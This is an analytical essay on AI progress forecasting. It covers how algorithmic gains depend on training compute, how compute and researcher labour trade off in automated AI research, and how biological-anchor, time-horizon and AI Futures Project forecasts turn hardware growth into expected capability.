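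A classical chess program does nearly all its calculation while it plays. A language model gets its abilities from training, which takes far more compute than producing one answer. An old computer with enough memory might run a modern language model slowly, but it could never have trained one.

According to a commenter on Christiano's post, the neural-network Go program KataGo plays at the level of a strong amateur on a single processor core with almost no search. Older programs could not reach that level even on large clusters. But nobody could have trained KataGo's network on hardware from 20 years earlier. Trained neural networks also run poorly on old machines. hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a neural chess program, needed about twice the compute of Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000, and some old machines could not have run it at all.

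Even the 32-fold result includes some of this effect. Stockfish has used a neural network to judge positions since version 12, so part of version 13's lead comes from training on modern computers. Chess may also be atypical. Another commenter argued that chess has a long, smooth record because it never had a sudden breakthrough, whereas for some other problems a single paper has cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude.

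The chess and SAT results show that software can lag well behind what existing hardware allows, but they provide little evidence on whether a modern training method would have helped someone with a small training budget.

### Testing the parts of a language model

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues directly tested whether better algorithms depend on more compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from Ho and colleagues' estimated trend, which implies a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency, and looked for the inventions behind that gain.

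First they ran ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each one, they replaced a single modern component with an older alternative and measured how much more training compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | Older alternative | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization (rescaling of values) before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87-fold |
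| AdamW, a method for updating parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

These savings don't multiply. Multiplying the separate savings from four changes made since 2017 gives a 3.55-fold reduction in compute, but a model with all four reversed needed only 1.33 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component does more harm in a modern design than in the design it was built for. If so, analysts who multiply the results of separate ablations will overstate progress.

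They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and was the leading design for language models before 2017. At this small scale, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs bring the total gain to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

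### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The missing factor could come from improvements that save more compute at larger scales. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. In both designs, the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9 fell as a power of compute, but at different rates. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer without the improvements made since 2017, and 0.067 for the LSTM.

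A small difference in exponents becomes important over many orders of magnitude. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) for the transformer and C^(−b) for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, the LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(a/b), so

saving ∝ C^(a/b − 1) = C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

The transformer's compute saving was 7.9-fold at about 1e15 FLOP and 29-fold at about 3e16 FLOP, so it grows about 2.4-fold with each ten-fold increase in compute. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2017 gives a 77-fold saving.

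The compute saved by switching from Kaplan and colleagues' recipe for dividing compute between parameters and data to Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe also depends on scale. By the study's formula, the newer recipe saves nothing at 1e19 FLOP, but reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3e22 FLOP and about seven at 1e23 FLOP. These figures use the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected, so the sizes of the savings are doubtful.

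For a typical notable model of 2023, at 1.3e22 FLOP, the estimated savings since the LSTM are as follows.

| Source | Saving at 1.3e22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan and colleagues' recipe | 352-fold |
| Change to Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements assumed to be the same at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data may explain part of that difference. At 1e16 FLOP, the whole gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years if chips double in performance every two years.

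The size of the large-scale gain is very uncertain. By the 6ND rule, the biggest transformer in the study used about 2e17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curve by a factor of more than 60,000 in compute. A 25% change in the gap between the two exponents would lower the total gain to 485-fold or raise it to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent years tuning large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, which might do better with similar tuning.

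The claim that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported, because an earlier study of speech models found the same pattern. The 2.6-fold figure for the other improvements may be too low. It includes only a two-fold gain from mixture-of-experts models, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that found a seven-fold gain at 1e22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 1e20 FLOP. Both studies found that the gain rose with compute.

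### Which improvements need scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) ask whether limits on chips would stop progress in algorithms. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears in large models. From published results, they estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain for the transformer and a 7- to 11-fold gain for mixture-of-experts, both of which they class as compute-dependent. Rotary encoding and layer normalization, which they class as compute-independent, each cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7.

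They then trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes. A gain below 1 means that the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Their classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
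| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two rows fit the theory, since changes that hurt the small model did almost no harm in the larger one. The first three rows fit it less well. Their combined saving fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size, so these improvements also depended on scale, but in the opposite direction. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped long before the models had finished learning. The results are also inconsistent, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified model at the larger size, which should have given it a gain above 1.

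Sanderson and colleagues conclude that freezing compute would slow progress but not stop it. That seems right, but the largest gains they report all come from advances they class as compute-dependent, so the slowdown could be severe.

Post-training may also depend on scale. Reinforcement learning needs a model that can already solve some of the training problems, so Forethought thinks the method probably works poorly on models below a certain size. Nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

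### Why a single yearly rate can mislead

If most gains depend on scale, the same discoveries produce different rates of progress for developers training with different amounts of compute. A 20-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 1.3-fold a year for someone training at 1e16 FLOP. The estimated 3,360-fold gain for larger models over the same period is 2.1-fold a year, and neither rate describes algorithmic progress in general.

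The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same design. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs improves by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with model size. If they have a constant two-fold gain over ordinary transformers, their efficiency relative to those doesn't improve at all. A forecaster who used LSTMs as the baseline would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress even though the design hadn't changed.

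This is a problem for forecasts of effective compute, which often project physical compute and algorithmic efficiency separately. The 63% annual efficiency gain in the example depends on training compute growing about four-fold a year. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead, as the computing power of newly sold chips does, efficiency measured against LSTMs would grow only about 40% a year. A slowdown in chips would therefore slow the growth of both physical compute and algorithmic efficiency.

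Effective compute may be undefined across a change of paradigm. It depends on how much compute the old method would need to match the new one, and if the old method stops improving before it reaches the new one's performance, no amount is enough. The old Go programs that could not match KataGo on any cluster may be an example. Nobody knows how much compute an LSTM would need to match a 2026 reasoning model, or whether it ever could. Forecasters can reduce the problem by comparing each generation of methods with the one just before it, at the scale developers use.

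Whether better algorithms depend on more compute also matters for proposals to limit AI by capping the size of training runs. According to one proposal for a cap of 1e24 FLOP, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, which would gradually make the cap ineffective. Forethought replies that this fall would be slower under a cap if most of it depended on ever larger runs. But if runs keep growing, trying to hold back algorithms alone would probably fail, because a method whose advantage increases with scale eventually becomes obvious, even in a poor implementation.

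### Compute and labour in research

Finding a better algorithm takes researchers and experiments. Economists call two such inputs substitutes if plenty of one largely makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if the scarcer one limits the result.

A standard formula for research effort F covers both cases:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute available for research, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The table shows how much research effort grows as labour increases, with compute fixed and γ set to 0.5.

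| Elasticity σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double research effort. It now matters in practice whether such a limit exists, because AI systems can do some of the labour and a developer can copy them far faster than it can hire people.

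### Two answers from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have used much more compute per employee as a result. They did, and the estimate of σ is 2.58.

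Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, that progress depends on a company's total research compute. It may instead depend on how many experiments the company can run near the size of its best model. As models grew, each such experiment took more compute, so its price rose faster than wages even though compute got cheaper. With this change the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

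The data cannot settle which version is right. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company in every year, even though the second version is meant to measure the effect of that number. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong", and Denain and Wu's figures suggest that experiments take several times as much compute as final runs. The first version has somewhat better data, but adding training compute to the regression completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct.

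The choice matters most for what happens if AI takes over research while the number of chips stays fixed. In the model, algorithms improve at a rate of

θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the present quality of the algorithms and θ a constant. The exponent φ describes whether earlier discoveries make the next one easier, and λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, which increases L. With substitutes, progress can keep accelerating if φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. With complements, F soon reaches a ceiling, and progress accelerates only if φ alone is greater than 1. Human researchers with constant resources could then have produced the same acceleration, which makes this condition implausible.

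### Research with a fixed number of chips

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, is among those who think AI progress could continue and even accelerate without more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, describes the evidence on compute as mixed. Three arguments support the view that existing chips could be enough for research.

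- More or better researchers can choose experiments more carefully and so waste less compute.
- Small experiments can stand in for large ones. If results from runs a thousandth of the size carry over, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas.
- Developers can improve an existing model repeatedly through post-training, without a new pre-training run each time.

The second argument is weaker than it looks. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to learn from small runs raises the number of experiments once but leaves σ unchanged. Removing the bottleneck would require that ability to keep improving. Scale-dependent algorithms make this harder because small tests can mislead researchers. A researcher who tested sparse attention only in the 50-million-parameter model would have dropped it. Kaplan and colleagues' recipe led to a larger mistake. Later researchers traced its error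 partly to the small size of the models behind it, and the loss from following it grew with every increase in scale.

But small experiments have also been very useful. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected that recipe with models much smaller than today's, and their correction has largely held up. If the number of chips were fixed, the largest training run would stop growing too, so researchers would no longer have to predict results at scales nobody has tried. Time would still limit them, since a frontier training run can take three months or more.

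Chan and colleagues also cite estimates of the returns to research effort, based on past progress in three areas of AI. A value above 1 means that, once AI does all the research, each improvement speeds up the next. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If they held and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. But researchers also had more compute each year, and some of the past gains may have come from this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, another recent model of automated research, deliberately leaves out limits on training and experiment compute.

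### What automated research showed in 2026

According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of the company's research and development largely on its own, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% by August. But current systems still fail at some tasks. GPT-6, for example, could not solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

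These figures measure the labour AI supplies, which is only one of the two inputs. A company in which AI does a quarter of the work may still be waiting for the same experiments to finish. A better test is whether models improve faster as a result. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the best ECI score rose faster than its trend, but developers' compute was also growing rapidly, and eight months is a short period.

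In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the whole feedback loop by estimating how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point on the ECI. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own, with no growth in compute or staff, if each point raised productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. They call this calculation rough and think the figure has been rising.

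Even if the acceleration passes 15%, it might not last. AI helps most where it can check its own work quickly, such as in making software run faster on a chip. If that software already runs at half the maximum possible speed, its speed can at most double. Progress then depends on the parts of research that AI speeds up less, which may include large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute any company uses to run AI researchers, so outsiders can't yet tell which input is scarce.

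Spare chips would be valuable in either case. With 100 times the original labour in the formula above, most of it supplied by AI, doubling the compute for experiments almost doubles research effort if σ is 0.5, but adds only about 5% if σ is 2.58. In the second case, using the extra chips to run twice as many AI researchers raises research effort by 94%.

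## How forecasters turn hardware growth into expected capability

To use hardware growth in a forecast, forecasters have to estimate what capability it will produce or when that capability will arrive. Some compare the compute that developers can afford with an estimate of what human-level AI would require. Others extend a trend in test results, or simulate how AI speeds up investment and research. The role of unused hardware varies by method, and some methods don't include it.

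### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, published a report on when a developer would be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The blogger Scott Alexander outlines her method in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. She estimated how much computation the human brain performs, and then how much training a neural network of the same computing power would need with the methods of the time. Better algorithms lower that requirement each year, while larger budgets and cheaper chips raise the amount a developer can buy. If everything grows at constant rates, the two meet after

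years = log(required compute ÷ affordable compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

The brain gives only a vague idea of how much compute is needed, so Cotra used several "anchors" and took a weighted average. One of the more extreme anchors was the computation in all animal brains throughout evolution. Cotra's median date was 2053. Six years later, Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in Astral Codex Ten put the required increase in compute at about twelve powers of ten.

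Her method tracks spending rather than the number of chips. It assumes that a developer willing to pay for a certain amount of compute can get it, so idle hardware elsewhere doesn't affect the forecast date. Poor utilization matters only because it raises the price of each useful FLOP. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has a similar structure, with separate projections for the compute requirement, algorithms, investment, and the availability and cost of compute.

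### A forecast from chips to capability

Starting from chips instead of budgets makes the assumptions about unused hardware explicit. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of the 16 million or so then running worldwide. A forecaster might assume that it puts a quarter of them into one 90-day run, which is within the range estimated for GPT-4.5. If each year the world's running stock triples, OpenAI's share of it grows by a third, and the fraction of its fleet used in the largest run grows by an eighth, then the number of chips in that run grows 4.5-fold a year (3 × 4/3 × 9/8).

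| Step | End of 2025 | Yearly growth | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips running worldwide (H100-equivalents) | 16 million | 3-fold | 144 million |
| Developer's share | 11% | 1.33-fold | 19% |
| Developer's chips | 1.74 million | 4-fold | 28 million |
| Part of the fleet in one run | 25% | 1.125-fold | 32% |
| Chips in the run | 435,000 | 4.5-fold | 8.8 million |
| MFU | 35% | None | 35% |
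| Training FLOP in 90 days | 1.2e27 | 4.5-fold | 2.4e28 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 3-fold | 9 |
| Effective compute (FLOP at 2025 efficiency) | 1.2e27 | 13.5-fold | 2.1e29 |

This is an illustration, and OpenAI has not confirmed a run of either size. Of the 4.5-fold growth, only the tripling of the world's chips comes from new hardware. The rest comes from one company taking a larger share of those chips and using more of its share for one model.

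Forecasters still have to convert the last row of the table into capability. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets that number so that the current growth in effective compute produces the index's current rise of 15 points a year. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, or 1.13 powers of ten, each tenfold increase is worth about 13 points, and the table implies a rise of 30 points over two years.

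The expected gain of 30 points in two years matches the past trend because the conversion from compute to points was fitted to that trend. Calculating the gain from hardware growth adds information only if one of the growth rates in the table is about to change. The conversion is also unreliable for individual models. It predicts that GPT-4.5's extra compute alone would put it 19 points above GPT-4, but the gap was 11. The AI Futures forecasters themselves write that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

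### What constant underuse changes

Write effective compute as u × K × A, where K is the rated capacity of the hardware, A is algorithmic efficiency, and u is the fraction of the capacity that does useful training. On a logarithmic scale the three growth rates add:

growth in effective compute = growth in u + growth in K + growth in A

If u stays constant, its growth is zero and it drops out of the sum, whether u is 35% or 5%. Suppose the true MFU in the worked forecast is 17.5%. Every figure for training FLOP is then double the true value, but the yearly growth is still 4.5-fold. Correcting the error doesn't change the prediction of a forecaster who fits benchmark scores to past compute, because the past totals were too high by the same factor as the projected ones.

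The error does matter when a forecaster compares compute with a fixed requirement, as Cotra did, or when somebody puts the unused capacity to work. Multiplying effective compute by m brings forward every later result by

months = 12 × ln m ÷ ln G

where G is the yearly growth factor of effective compute. A tenfold reserve is worth 12 × 2.30 ÷ 2.60, or about 11 months, if effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. The next table also shows the result if physical compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, like the computing power of newly sold AI chips, while algorithms still improve three-fold.

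| One-time change | Months gained at 13.5-fold growth | Months gained at 7.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| MFU from 35% to 50% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| MFU doubled | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Tenfold reserve released | 11 | 14 |
| Hundredfold reserve released | 21 | 27 |

Once the reserve is in use, growth returns to its former rate from a higher level. A model that the trend would have produced in late 2028 appears at the start of that year instead, and later models also arrive about 11 months early. That could be very important to a government preparing for such a model. But an 11-month error is small compared with the uncertainty about growth itself, since halving the logarithm of G doubles the time to any distant goal.

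### What Cotra got right and wrong

The record of Cotra's biological anchors report fits this arithmetic. Her model and a later one built on it both expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. In 2025 John Crox reviewed the later model, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and the latest projections of companies' plans, and put the growth at 10.7-fold a year. Alexander applies Crox's results to Cotra's report as well.

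Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, even though few people in 2020 expected companies to spend so much on data centres. She ignored the growing length of training runs. Her largest mistake was expecting algorithms to become only 1.3 times as efficient each year, whereas Crox used 3.0. Her numbers implied that physical compute would grow 2.8-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold on his. Algorithms therefore account for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale.

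Dividing twelve powers of ten by each growth rate shows how this changed the forecast. This calculation is much cruder than Cotra's model, so the differences between the totals matter more than the totals themselves.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cover twelve powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
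| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

By the same calculation, if Cotra had overlooked a tenfold stock of idle hardware, including it would have moved her date less than two years earlier, while her error about algorithmic progress shifted the date by about nine years.

She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was Hernandez and Brown's estimate of a 1.7-fold improvement a year in image recognition. She chose a slower rate because researchers can improve directly on a narrow test with a clear score, and nobody could yet do that for transformative AI. Alexander thinks she should have adjusted the rate upward, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while work at the frontier still had plenty of room for improvement.

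When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into the later model, the model gave a date of 2030 for AGI. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound and one input ruined the forecast. The evidence for that is weaker than he suggests, because 2030 matches current opinion, not an observed event. The growth rates can be checked against six years of data, but nobody has trained a transformative AI, so the compute requirement remains a guess. The three-fold rate for algorithms is also only one estimate from a wide range.

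### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2021 that the whole approach was mistaken, because he did not trust the anchors and expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this to aviation. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could in 1920, and a yearly efficiency gain would describe that change poorly. Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's date was too late either way. If deep learning worked well, human-level AI would come sooner than the 2050s, and if it didn't, researchers would have decades to find something better.

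Alexander replies that no such paradigm had appeared by 2026, that scaling laws had mostly held, and that measures of progress had moved fairly smoothly. He counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a real break in the trend, but one too small to explain much of an error spread over twelve powers of ten. He also defends the anchors, since the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the one he finds most plausible, a brain-sized system that can plan over hours or days, barely changes the model's result. But he concedes that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date.

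This answers the objection for the years since 2020, but not for future years. A new learning algorithm of the kind Steven Byrnes expects could still suddenly make existing chips far more productive, and forecasters could not predict it from trends in effective compute. But Yudkowsky's argument gave no way to estimate when that might happen, while Cotra's was specific enough for others to find its mistake.

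Two other critics came closer to identifying the report's actual fault. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly objected that the report depended on Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing, but that dependence mattered little in the end. He added, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used single values where it should have used ranges. The model had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median.

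### Time horizons when compute slows down

Another common scale for such forecasts is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly in software. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year, and according to Alexander it was approaching one day in 2026.

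The forecast depends on which line is extended. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* finds that requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% shifts a forecast by only a few months at the recent pace of progress, and by about a year at the slower long-run pace. It advises against extending either line much past one month of work, because by then AI may be speeding up research, and compute growth may slow around 2030.

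Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what such a slowdown would do. They assume that the horizon depends on effective training compute, and that algorithms improve only through experiments, which also take compute. Their model contains the following long-run relation, with growth measured on a logarithmic scale:

growth in algorithmic efficiency = r × growth in experiment compute

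If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, both grow at the same rate, and

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth in research compute

γ is the percentage gain in the horizon from a 1% increase in effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because the horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates from 2018 to 2025. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

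Whitfill and colleagues use values of about 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for r. Multiplying γ by 1 + r gives about 0.89, so the horizon should grow almost as fast as research compute, and the two lines do have nearly the same slope in OpenAI's record. To convert dollars to FLOP, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what the chips cost and how well OpenAI used them. Constant underuse, or a constant error in those guesses, does little harm to the forecast because it moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, and the forecast depends only on the slope.

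One test compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. On a logarithmic plot, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results. Adjusting for models trained on too little text for their size raised this to 95%. The largest models still fell slightly below the line, which suggests that the slope, γ, may decline as compute grows.

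The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute keeps growing at a similar rate until about 2028 and then slows. A horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Delays are longer for longer tasks because models reach the short ones before the slowdown begins. If γ declines, the delays grow. A one-week horizon then arrives seven years late, compared with two years late when γ is constant.

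Adding researchers to the model changes these results only slightly. With OpenAI's workforce growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But Whitfill and colleagues state that their model still excludes any acceleration driven by AI labour, and that it would stop being accurate once one began.

The value of r also affects how many months of progress a reserve represents. The 11 months calculated above apply if the extra compute goes only into training. If a developer also used a tenfold reserve for experiments, algorithms would eventually become about nine times (10^0.95) as efficient as they would otherwise have been. Effective compute would then be 89 times higher, equal to about 21 months of growth at 13.5-fold per year. Part of this gain would arrive late because researchers would need time to find those algorithms.

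### When the growth rate itself is wrong

Unused hardware causes lasting forecast errors when its share changes. Suppose that MFU rose from 20% to 40% over the past four years. That increase would have added 19% a year to the growth of training compute. A forecaster who extends the trend in training compute for another four years then assumes an MFU of 80%, far above the 35–50% that well-tuned runs usually reach.

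A reserve that developers use up gradually has the same effect and is easy to mistake for normal growth. For example, a developer's research compute might grow 2.5-fold a year. If its final training runs start with a tenth of that compute, they can grow 4.5-fold a year as long as their share rises 1.8-fold a year. The path below applies Whitfill and colleagues' value for r to experiments. Its numbers are only approximate because it assumes that their long-run relation takes effect immediately.

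| Year | Final runs' share at year's end | Growth in training compute | Growth in experiment compute | Algorithmic progress | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.2-fold | 9.8-fold |
| 2 | 32% | 4.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 2.0-fold | 8.9-fold |
| 3 | 58% | 4.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold | 6.8-fold |
| 4, with a constant share | 58% | 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.4-fold | 6.0-fold |

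The share of the company's research compute used for final training runs can't rise 1.8-fold again in the fourth year, because it would reach 105%. Growth in training compute therefore looks steady for three years and then slows abruptly. Growth in effective compute slows earlier, because training takes chips away from the experiments that improve algorithms, but someone who tracked only the largest training runs would miss this.

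Something like this may already be happening. Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that developers could keep training compute growing five-fold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their total compute, even if that total grew more slowly. The share given to training has a limit, as do the length of training runs and a developer's share of the world's chips.

Scale-dependent algorithms make the mistake worse, because a forecaster who lowers the 4.5-fold rate but not the three-fold rate will still predict too much progress.

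### Models with feedback

In the calculations so far, AI capability does not affect how fast the inputs grow. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centred model, which Crox later reviewed, extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. As AI takes over more tasks, it raises investment and does more of the software and hardware research. This moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, has a similar feedback loop in which investors pay for compute, which lets AI automate more work, and the proceeds pay for further investment.

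Such models can overestimate how quickly idle capacity will be put to use. According to Epoch AI's article of September 2025, GATE implies that the best investment in AI "today" would be $25 trillion, a result the article calls dubious. Real investors don't know the returns in advance and prefer to proceed in steps. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. GATE also does little to account explicitly for construction times. A model in which money moves at once to its most profitable use will therefore predict a sudden jump, when the actual investment and construction would take years.

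*How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute?* points out that Davidson's model, GATE and the AI Futures Project's own earlier model all multiply the total compute ever spent on training by the latest software efficiency. In these models, a new algorithm instantly improves training that finished years ago, but a real developer has to train again, or train further, to benefit.

In the article's alternative model, training is continuous and effective compute grows by T × S a year, where T is the current training speed in FLOP a year and S is the current software efficiency. The article uses this model to estimate how much slower a company would progress with a tenth of its research compute. The cut applies equally to experiments, the chips that run AI researchers, and final training runs, and compute stays constant afterwards.

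Progress at first falls to a tenth of its former rate. It then recovers somewhat, because software keeps improving while the model itself gains slowly, so each new FLOP adds proportionally more. Under the article's assumptions, the slowdown settles at

N = (q × 10^d)^(1/(1 + d))

where q is the factor by which research effort falls and d measures how quickly further software improvements get harder to find. If software gets no harder to improve (d = 0), progress slows only as much as research does. If it gets harder very quickly, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. With the made-up values q = 4 and d = 1, N is the square root of 40, or 6.3. Simulations with the AI Futures Project's ranges for its inputs gave a median of about 6, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

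Conversely, a company that had been using a tenth of its research chips could progress very roughly six times as fast once it used them all. The article compares two companies whose compute has stopped growing, so this doesn't contradict the estimate that a tenfold reserve is worth 11 months. When compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a company without the reserve has ten times as much hardware within about 18 months anyway, so a reserve is worth most when new chips are hard to get.

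### The AI Futures forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts of this kind and revises them every few months. Its model tracks a company's research compute and software efficiency, and predicts when AI will reach certain milestones. One milestone is the automated coder, which the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

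AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because its estimate of how much AI would help before then was lower. The April update reversed part of this change, moving Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

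Until August, the forecasters used METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. They had come to distrust this method because nobody knows what horizon, if any, corresponds to replacing every engineer, so they added two others. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

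The other method, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2 in August 2026. He expected the uplift minus one to double every five months and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. This simple version does not include hardware, but the full model adjusts the path for changes in compute growth.

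Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date. The methods are less independent than this agreement suggests, because each one only sets the requirement. The model then uses the same projection of compute and software to estimate when a developer will meet it, so an error in that projection would shift all three dates together. The August update says that the input data were "somewhat rough" and that nobody had revised them since December. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, noted that the data did not properly reflect a rumoured "pretraining overhang", which might make progress in 2026 faster than the trend.

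On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the capabilities index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

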